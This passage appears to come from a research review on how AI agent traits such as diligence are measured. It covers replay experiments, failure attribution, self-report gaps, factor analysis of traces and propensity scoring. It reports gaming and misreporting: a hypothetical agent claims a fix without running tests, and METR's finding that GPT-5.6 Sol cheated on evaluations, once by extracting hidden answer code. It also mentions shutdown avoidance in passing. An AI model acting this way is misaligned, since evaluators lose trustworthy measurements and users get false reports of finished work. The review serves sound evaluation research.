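The translation layer meets this requirement for the task, because the same sequence of actions succeeds under either name. Swapping the order of two tabs also meets it. Other changes are more debatable, such as two of the eight rewrites that de Zarzà and colleagues used, which moved the problem into an academic or a business setting. The right answer to a reasoning problem stays the same, but a cautious agent might reasonably act differently in a company's accounts than in a classroom exercise. A change can therefore be harmless in a test of reasoning but not in a test of caution. A practical way to check wordings is to have people who have not seen the results judge whether two versions describe the same task.

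Whether a change appears to affect an agent also depends on the outcome measured. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which alters users' wording, procedures, earlier context and tool specifications, reports that success rates can look unchanged even when token efficiency falls sharply. If the trait being studied is diligence, a rewording that makes an agent work much longer for the same result can't be treated as harmless.

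A statistically insignificant difference does not establish that an agent behaves the same under both conditions. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 100 runs under one wording and 25 of 100 under another. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points. Showing that the difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction would take about 500 runs per wording, even if the observed rates were identical. The experimenter also needs to repeat runs with the original wording, because some responses will differ even when nothing has changed.

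### The cause of a single run

Suppose a nudge raises the rate at which an agent chooses a product from 50% to 70%. In one run, the agent saw the nudge and chose the product. Did the nudge cause that choice?

The average effect gives only a wide range for the probability that the nudge made the difference in a run that chose the product. With the nudge, 70 of every 100 runs choose the product. Without it, 50 choose the product and 50 reject it. So at least 20 of the 70 runs would have rejected the product without the nudge, and at most 50 would have. The probability is therefore between 29% (20/70) and 71% (50/70).

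An agent's own account of its decision is a poor substitute for a randomised experiment. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' written reasoning and name the deciding factors, but they trust the experiment more because the reasoning may not reflect how the agents decided.

Replaying the run gives better evidence. Suppose the bug-fixing agent declared success without running its tests, and a researcher suspects that the harness had dropped a reminder when it summarised the history. The researcher restores the repository and the context to the moment before the closing message, then lets the agent continue 20 times with the reminder put back and 20 times without it. If the agent skips the tests in 3 of the continuations with the reminder and 18 of those without it, the missing reminder greatly increased the chance of skipping the tests at that point. This is still an average effect,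 but over continuations of one run instead of over all runs. To find out what would have happened in this exact run, the researcher would also have to reproduce its random draws, which may be impossible with a model on a provider's servers.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists several other edits to an agent's history. A researcher can repair an earlier error, insert one, substitute filler of the same length, or change only the text's apparent source. The paper cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim between the model's own reasoning and a user, tool or memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

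Editing the history leaves the environment unchanged, including any damage the agent has already done, and that damage can greatly reduce later performance. On ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive bugs in one repository, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct repository and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work.

Replay also fails if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed script in place of a model and an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every divergence. Comparing the copies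 with each other would have missed the fault, as would comparing final scores, which never changed. The test does not show how much such faults would alter a model's behaviour.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Replays take a lot of compute, so many researchers instead have a language model read the trace of a failed run and name the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent LLM systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and accuracy was lower on longer logs.

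Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10% accuracy, while a small model trained for the task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first narrow the search to a stretch of the log and then look for the step within it. This improved step-level accuracy by up to 24.27% over other methods.

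The reference labels are also a problem. Who&When defines the decisive step by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but people labelled the steps by reading the logs, without making the corrections and rerunning the agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are often ambiguous. A method that disagrees with them might occasionally be right.

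*Who&When Pro* constructs its labels instead. It replays a successful run up to some step, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only cases where the outcome changed from success to failure, which left 12,326 failed runs. These labels have a much better causal basis, but if a run would sometimes have failed from that step even without the error, a few of the retained failures are coincidences. Injected errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

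*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples the model's output at one step, runs the agent forward from there and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. The method needs no reader, but so far it has been validated only on synthetic cases with known causes.

Most explanations of agent failures still come from reading finished traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two LLMs check 41 failure-analysis papers for studies that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from it. One LLM found one such paper and the other found three. Without this step, researchers can mistake a frequent habit for a cause. Cemri and colleagues sorted agent failures into 14 types and noted that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. An agent that often skips its tests may well be less diligent than others, but a skipped test in a failed run does not show that skipping it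 caused the failure.

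## How are traits estimated from records of what agents did?

A trait has to recur, so estimating one requires records of many runs by many models. Personality psychologists sort evidence about a person into what the person says about themselves (self-report), what others say about them (informant report), and what they do (behaviour). All three kinds of evidence are available for language models. Giving a model a questionnaire costs almost nothing, a second model can act as the informant, and public benchmarks have released hundreds of thousands of traces recording what agents did.

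### What models say about themselves

*The Personality Illusion* gave 12 models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task tested risk-taking by having a model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards added points and bad ones subtracted them. Another tested sycophancy by having a model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the question again with a user's opposing opinion. About 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely changed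 its sycophancy.

This test is strict because a self-report that predicts behaviour in a direction not seen in people counts as a failure. The results for individual models also come from separate fits, so each model's self-reports varied only with the system prompt, the randomness setting and chance. A model can therefore fail even if models that call themselves cautious act more cautiously than other models. The largest Qwen model matched the direction seen in people in 82% of cases and was the only one clearly above chance. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model.

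*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that models and people report with the values their choices express. Ten models and 47 people filled in a questionnaire on ten values, such as security and benevolence. They then responded to everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit by choosing one of four actions, each expressing a different value. Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

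With ten data points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so these figures are not enough to conclude that models are less consistent than people. They also don't establish whether models that express more benevolent values make more benevolent choices, because the ten models chose almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair. The models also selected each "action" from a list rather than carrying it out in an environment.

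Models may fail these tests only because the questionnaires ask about human traits. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras identified five traits from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 for the same traits.

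The self-reports were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low correlation. If human ratings have a reliability of r, a perfect self-report should have an expected correlation of √r with them. The guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which gives a ceiling of 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

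Verbosity did better, at 0.40, but its interval included zero and it hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. The self-reports also disagreed across formats. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements.

All of this concerns models that answer questions, but Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the gap between moral judgement and action widens sharply when models act as agents. In stress tests with conflicting goals or social pressure, models that do well on benchmarks of moral judgement have acted destructively.

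### What judges say about them

Contreras also had three LLMs rate all 2,500 responses, with no judge rating models from its own provider. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, so an LLM judge is a much better source than the model's own description. But LLM judges can share a bias, and when they do, agreement between them doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. For example, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were largely measuring length.

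For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18. A researcher who used LLM judges to validate the questionnaire would have concluded that it was valid. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests), so it is a reason for caution about LLM judges rather than an established result.

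Human raters are an imperfect standard, and a judge is easier to check against a trait set in advance. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, play 50 rounds of simple economic games against a scripted partner. The script fixed how often the partner cooperated and how often it carried out its moves successfully. In each round, they asked the model whether its partner was cooperative and competent. They scored the answers with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither.

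In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model's F1 score for inferring its partner's cooperativeness was 0.43 when it only reasoned about past moves and 0.73 when it also kept a written profile of the partner's traits. When partners acted out of character 15% of the time, the scores fell to 0.02 and 0.49. Counting moves would have done much better, because the model could see every move, and after five rounds the more frequent move reveals such a partner's type 97% of the time. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that when a trait depends on how often an agent does something, researchers should count how often it happens before asking a judge for an impression.

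### From 345,667 traces to 79 features

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) use large-scale counting in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. Their method, A-B-D (for "Agent Behavioral-Data"), starts with 345,667 traces that others had published from 21 benchmarks. They removed unusable records, sorted the rest into 12 types of task, and kept at most 30 traces for each combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 traces from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

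How the traces were selected affects what they can show. Zhao and colleagues dropped runs with fewer than five steps, which excludes one form of laziness, giving up almost at once. They also balanced successes and failures where they could, so failures may be overrepresented for a model that rarely fails. Two collections of runs on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, supply 51% of the final traces, although Zhao and colleagues write that no single source dominates.

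One study describes each trace with 318 features. Of these, 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, negations and politeness. The other 211 use a scheme from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that sorts what agents do into ten groups, including planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating. The LLM gpt-oss-120b read all 947,383 steps and attached up to three of the scheme's labels to short quotations from each step. These 211 features record how often each label occurs, which labels occur together, which labels follow others, and at what stage of the run they occur.

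Next, Zhao and colleagues try to remove the influence of task and harness. For each feature, they fit

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

where y is the feature's value in one trace, μ is a baseline and e is whatever remains. They then subtract the estimated task and harness effects from y. The model term has to be in the equation even though they do not subtract it. Without it, if one model supplied most of a harness's traces, the harness effect would absorb that model's habits. For the same reason, they exclude harnesses that only one model used.

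Each feature then has to pass three filters.

| Filter | Requirement | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's traces on a task give similar averages | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Differences between models carry over from one type of task to another | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the variation lies between models | Share of 0.10 | 79 |

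The last threshold is low, requiring only a tenth of the remaining variance to lie between models rather than between traces of the same model. Suppose a feature is exactly at the threshold and normally distributed. If one model's average is a standard deviation above another's (measured across models), a random trace from the first will have the higher value only 59% of the time. For the share of behaviour labelled as planning, where the between-model share is 0.24, the same calculation gives 65%. The between-model share is below 0.5 for all 79 features, so most of the remaining variation in each is within models.

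A feature like this can still distinguish models' averages. With about 350 independent traces per model, the averages would have a reliability of 0.97 even for a feature at the threshold. The profiles can therefore be precise as averages but predict little about how an agent will behave in its next run.

### Six factors and their names

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis to reduce the remaining features to a few hidden variables, or factors. They found two among the 31 behavioural features and four among the 48 linguistic ones.

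| Factor | What a high score reflects | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses each observation before acting | Kimi-K2.7-Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models | The GPT-5 Codex models |
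| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | The Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks, with words such as "Great" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, MiniMax-M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

The features only partly support the trait names. "Responsible" mostly measures polite, collaborative wording, so an agent could score highly on it while deleting a user's files. "Talkative" does not measure length. "Planful" measures whether a model states plans, even if it doesn't follow them.

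The data do not determine the factors either. The analysis approximates the table of correlations between features, R, as

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Λ lists each feature's loadings, which show how strongly it depends on each factor, and Ψ contains the variance that a feature does not share with the others. Any rotation T of the factors satisfies TTᵀ = I, so

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The table below uses three of the published features to show a 45-degree rotation of the two behavioural factors. The rotated factors fit exactly as well as the originals.

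| Feature | Planful | Deliberate | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planning | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Share of reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| Share of executing, last third of the run | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.86 | 0.01 |

New factor 1 seems to measure how much an agent writes about its work relative to doing it, and new factor 2 contrasts planning with analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most planful model, would score about 0.6 on new factor 1, compared with about 2.6 for Kimi-K2.7-Code. Both descriptions fit the correlations equally well.

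Zhao and colleagues used varimax, a standard rule that selects the rotation in which each feature depends strongly on as few factors as possible. Varimax also keeps the factors uncorrelated, whereas Contreras used a rule that allows them to correlate. The studies also chose the number of factors differently. Zhao and colleagues kept every factor that was stronger than those in random data. Contreras got 19 factors from the same test, but judged most of them to be artefacts and settled on five.

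Given these choices, most of the factors are stable. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. Both behavioural factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The linguistic factors were less stable, and no factor matched "absolutist" when dialogue tasks were left out. The procedure therefore gives similar factors on similar data, but every repeat used the same rotation rule, so the results are not evidence for that rule or for the factors' names.

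### Self-report, success and release date

Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Among the pairs that should match, energetic behaviour correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and planfulness with conscientiousness at 0.12. "Responsible" and agreeableness correlated at 0.20 in the wrong direction.

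In people, a self-reported trait typically correlates with matching behaviour at about 0.30, and Zhao and colleagues describe their correlations for models as much weaker. Their published p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.18 to 0.31 for extraversion and −0.13 to 0.35 for conscientiousness. Both intervals just include 0.30. The behaviours also match the traits only loosely, since saying "Great, let me check" is at best a small part of extraversion. The results are consistent with the gap that Contreras found, but they are weaker evidence for it than the number of traces suggests.

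Planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly aids success. But planfulness also correlated with release date at 0.42, and newer models may succeed more often for other reasons. If success and release date correlate at 0.6, for example, the correlation between planfulness and success falls to about 0.18 among models of the same age. The success rates are also raw averages, even though different models attempted different tasks.

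Release date was more strongly related to style, with newer models scoring much lower on "responsible" (−0.68) and "energetic" (−0.53). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agentic work rewards carrying out tasks tersely over conversing. This explanation is plausible but untested.

### Does the profile belong to the model?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the profile is "a property of the model itself". Their adjustment is additive, so it supports this only if models and harnesses do not interact. If they do, a model's adjusted average becomes

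γ(model) + Σ w(harness) × δ(model, harness)

where δ is the interaction and w is the share of the model's traces that come from each harness.

Suppose one model states a plan in 40% of its steps in harness X and 20% in harness Y, and another does the reverse. Each model averages 30% across the two harnesses, and each harness averages 30% across the two models, so the adjustment subtracts nothing. If 90% of both models' traces come from X, the first model will score 38% and the second 22%. The three filters would not catch this difference, which would recur in random halves of the data and, if the models kept the same mix of harnesses, in other types of task.

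Nobody knows how large the problem is here, because the earlier estimates of these interactions were very uncertain. It would help to repeat the analysis leaving out one harness at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did with tasks. A more direct test would be to score each model separately in two harnesses and check whether the scores agree.

The published scores may contain one such check by accident, because Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice under slightly different names. Its two scores for planfulness are −0.69 and −0.03. Its scores for "absolutist" are 2.38, among the highest of any model, and −0.66, which is below average. If both entries are the same model, this gap of about three standard deviations must come from differences in the tasks, harnesses or logging, or from chance.

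Incomplete logs are a particular concern because the analysis treats reasoning text as behaviour. Some developers hide their models' reasoning or release only a summary, and a plan missing from the log cannot count towards planfulness. Of the 18 OpenAI models in the study, 15 score below average on planfulness. The appendices do not record which traces contained full reasoning, summaries or none, so missing text could have lowered some of these scores.

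Hidden reasoning probably does not account for the whole pattern. GPT-4.1, which does not produce hidden reasoning, scores −1.10. The two gpt-oss models score −1.28 and −1.71, although anyone who runs them can read their reasoning if the harness saved it. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 score above average. Zhao and colleagues could settle much of this by rescoring every model on its visible messages and tool calls alone.

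### How well the annotator agrees with people

The two behavioural factors also depend on whether gpt-oss-120b labels steps correctly. Zhao and colleagues compared its labels with those of one person, who labelled 56 steps from eight traces. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The person found planning in 11 steps and the LLM in 22, and the published figures imply that both found it in only seven. The LLM found reasoning in 18 steps, and the person agreed on four of those.

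The labelling scheme had looked much more reliable when Gao and colleagues introduced it. Two of its developers agreed with each other at κ = 0.87 on the ten main groups, and an LLM agreed with one of them at 0.74. Both figures come from labelling 20 sentences from research papers, which already describe in plain words what an agent does, while raw traces contain no such descriptions.

With hundreds of traces per model, random labelling errors mostly average out, but systematic errors remain. If the annotator counts "Let me check the config file" as a plan but overlooks a terse "config next", it will consistently rate a chatty model as more planful than a terse one. The stability filter cannot detect this bias because the same annotator labels both halves of the data. Detecting it would take human labels for each model, and 56 steps are too few for even one model. The annotator is also one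 of the 80 subjects, so it labelled its own traces. The linguistic factors avoid these errors because a program counts the words, but they still depend on what the log contains.

Narrower labels may be easier to check and closer to a trait such as diligence. Gao and colleagues found a failed repair of a web framework in which the agent noted that it should test its changes and that it could not run a server, then submitted anyway. They looked for the same pattern in 32 traces from one harness and found it in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference that chance would often produce. A person can verify each of those five cases by reading a few lines, but can't verify a factor score built from 31 features this way.

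## Was the agent unable, disinclined, or pursuing something else?

A researcher who counts skipped tests over thousands of runs can learn very precisely how often an agent skips them without learning why. Suppose the bug-fixing agent edits the login code, runs nothing and reports that the bug is fixed. At least four explanations fit this trace:

- The model cannot work out how to start this repository's test suite.
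- The model can run the tests but tends to cut corners unless someone tells it not to.
- The instructions said to touch only the login code, and the model took this to rule out running anything else.
- The model is optimising something else, perhaps because a grader in training rewarded confident closing messages and never checked for tests.

A developer would respond to these with a better tool description, a standing instruction, clearer wording or a change to the training. A factor score such as "planful" is not enough to choose among these fixes, because it too summarises only what agents did.

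Ordering the agent to run its tests separates inability from the other three explanations. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, the other three remain, because all of them predict that it would obey. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the same distinction between capability and propensity. An AI system may try to avoid being shut down without knowing how, or know how but show no tendency to do it.

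### Too little and too much of a tendency

Item response theory, the basis of the separate ability scores for models and harnesses, usually treats success as a matter of ability. Its two-parameter model is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the subject's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it never falls as ability increases.

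More of a tendency can hurt. An agent with too little caution deletes files it should have kept, and one with too much asks permission for every edit. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task an interval, from bₗ to bᵤ, within which a tendency θ should lie:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a′(bᵤ − θ))

The first σ falls towards zero when the subject has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. The other two terms depend on half the interval's width, r = (bᵤ − bₗ)/2:

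a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

A raises the curve's peak to 1 at the middle of the interval. The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at both ends.

For example, one item offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the interval runs from −3 to 1, so only a very risk-seeking subject would choose the 1% chance of $500, but a slightly risk-averse one would take the $10. With a = 1, the half-width is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08.

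| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing correctly | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

The ability model is the special case of this formula in which too much of the tendency can never cause failure, so bᵤ goes to infinity and the second σ becomes 1.

With a two-sided curve, the same success rate can fit two different trait levels, which does not happen in the ability model. A success rate of 17% on this item fits both a reckless subject at −4 and a timid one at 2. A second item with an interval from −1 to 3 would separate them, because the timid subject would succeed 90% of the time and the reckless one less than 1%. Their wrong answers would also distinguish them, since a timid subject takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, but the estimation method uses only whether each answer was correct.

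Using an interval instead of a single number also distinguishes tasks where success requires perfect neutrality from tasks where the tendency makes no difference. The interval's midpoint is zero in both cases, but the interval has no width in the first and no limits in the second.

### Does measuring tendencies improve prediction?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on about 350 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one doesn't know about). They kept the questions easy so that a lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 set each question's interval by using a written rubric to judge, for each level of bias, whether a subject with that level would still answer correctly.

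System prompts then pushed each model toward seven levels of each tendency, from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the measured level correlated at 0.9 or higher with the level in the prompt. This is good evidence that the scale responds to a bias when there is one, but the bias here came from instructions, so it was not a trait of the model.

The estimates for models without such a prompt are less convincing. Llama 3.2 appeared strongly risk-seeking by default, at −2.79, but a prompt asking for no preference either way moved it to 1.33, which is risk-averse. GPT-4o and o1 had identical estimates of −1.34 for risk aversion. The standard error was only 0.02, but that is no reason to trust the estimates, because the reported measure of fit was slightly below zero for both models. Such a value would normally mean that the fitted curve predicted the answers no better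 than a constant would. For 11 of the 12 models, the fit for default risk aversion was 0.12 or lower, though some low values are expected because a nearly neutral model gets most questions right and leaves little variation to explain.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether tendencies help predict success on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly, first using ratings of the abilities the question requires, then adding the intervals for tendencies. They scored it with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

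The second test used six public benchmarks that were not designed around a tendency. The intervals made almost no difference when the classifier was trained on questions from the same benchmarks (a gain of 0.0015), but they helped a little on a benchmark left out of its training data (0.019, p = 0.007).

The gains are modest. The classifier received each question's interval but not the model's own estimated level, so the experiment shows only that intervals help predict which questions models are likely to get wrong. A stronger test would measure a model's level on one set of tasks and use it to predict the model's errors on another. All the tasks were short-answer questions, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave agents on long tasks to future work.

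### A battery of 28 tendencies

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a much larger set of materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It contains rubrics and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, the Big Five personality traits, cooperativeness, Machiavellianism and ten basic human values. The researchers have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities.

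GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a chosen interval. As a check on whether an LLM could recover that interval, GPT-5.1 then judged it from the question and the rubric alone. The judged interval matched the chosen one exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

A very crude strategy would beat the second figure. Every intended interval has one end at an extreme of the scale, −3 or +3, and the other end takes one of three neighbouring values, each equally often. A judge that identified only the correct extreme, and always chose the middle value for the other end, would be within one level every time and exactly right a third of the time. The published agreement rates therefore give little evidence that GPT-5.1 can distinguish a mild bias from a strong one. Romero and colleagues say that the comparison checks only internal consistency, because the same rubrics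 produced both the questions and the judgements.

Conscientiousness, the closest of the 28 to diligence, has only 72 questions. A question written for one extreme can detect too much of a tendency or too little, but not both, so no single question has the two-sided interval that motivated the model. A full set of questions can still locate a subject from both sides.

### When an agent cheats on a test of ability

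A tendency can also distort a measurement of ability. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

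| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so even the model's rank depends on the scoring rule.

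Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 30. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, excluding it gives 57%, and counting it as success gives 70%. We want to measure the agent's ability, meaning the share of tasks it would solve if it did not cheat. That share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, because the agent might have been able to solve all, some or none of the 30 tasks it cheated on. The 57% is correct only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. In METR's case, excluding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks.

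Closing the loopholes and running those tasks again would settle the matter, since the agent would have to solve them or fail. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. If so, two harnesses could produce different time horizons for a model whose underlying ability is the same in both.

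### Many rewards, one policy

Once a researcher has established that the agent can run its tests and chooses not to, the next question is what it is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal study of this question. It starts from a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, and looks for a *reward function* that the policy would maximise. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation.

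A hypothetical agent can either test its repair or submit it at once, and it always submits at once. The table gives four reward functions that make this choice optimal, and how the agent would act under each if the researcher added a bonus of 10 for testing.

| Reward for submitting | Reward for testing | With a bonus of 10 for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Tests |
| 100 | 99 | Tests |
| −5 | −50 | Submits |
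| 0 | 0 | Tests |

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identifies as a key difficulty that there are many of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows, for several kinds of data, how much ambiguity about the reward remains even when the data are unlimited.

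They also show when the ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a researcher would observe if the true reward were R, and g(R) the answer that the researcher needs. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This has the same form as Basse and Bojinov's definition of identifiability. All four rewards imply that the agent will submit next time in the same situation, so a researcher can make that prediction without choosing between them, but has to choose to know whether a bonus would change the agent's behaviour.

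Varying the environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity. The researcher can find the gap between the two rewards by raising the bonus until the agent switches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result for agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness. Observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, resolves the ambiguity. But results like this assume the researcher already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

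### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

An agent may submit untested code because it places little value on correct code, or because it underestimates how often its code is wrong. Say that it runs the tests whenever

k × p × v > c

where p is the true probability of a bug, v is the value it places on catching one, and c is the cost of testing. The factor k describes its judgement. It is 1 if the agent estimates the risk correctly and less than 1 if it is overconfident.

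Suppose that when 20% of repairs contain a bug, the agent tests only if the cost is below 4. Then k × v must be 4 / 0.2 = 20. This fits an agent with accurate judgement and a moderate concern for bugs (k = 1, v = 20), but also an overconfident agent that cares five times as much (k = 0.2, v = 100). If the bug rate rises to 50%, both will test at any cost below 10. Varying the cost and the true risk therefore cannot distinguish the two agents.

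Telling the agent the true bug rate might help distinguish the two cases. If the overconfident agent accepted the figure, it would be willing to test at five times the cost the other would accept. But this experiment adds the assumption that the agent believes what it reads and acts on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p (no longer a probability) is a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

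Such a planner is plainly a cheat, and one would expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation of a policy π already contains enough information to compute π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three:

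- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations. Reversing both parts of any explanation leaves its complexity almost unchanged. An agent that competently pursues correct code has the same policy as one that wants broken code and always picks the worst means of getting it, so varying the environment cannot distinguish them.

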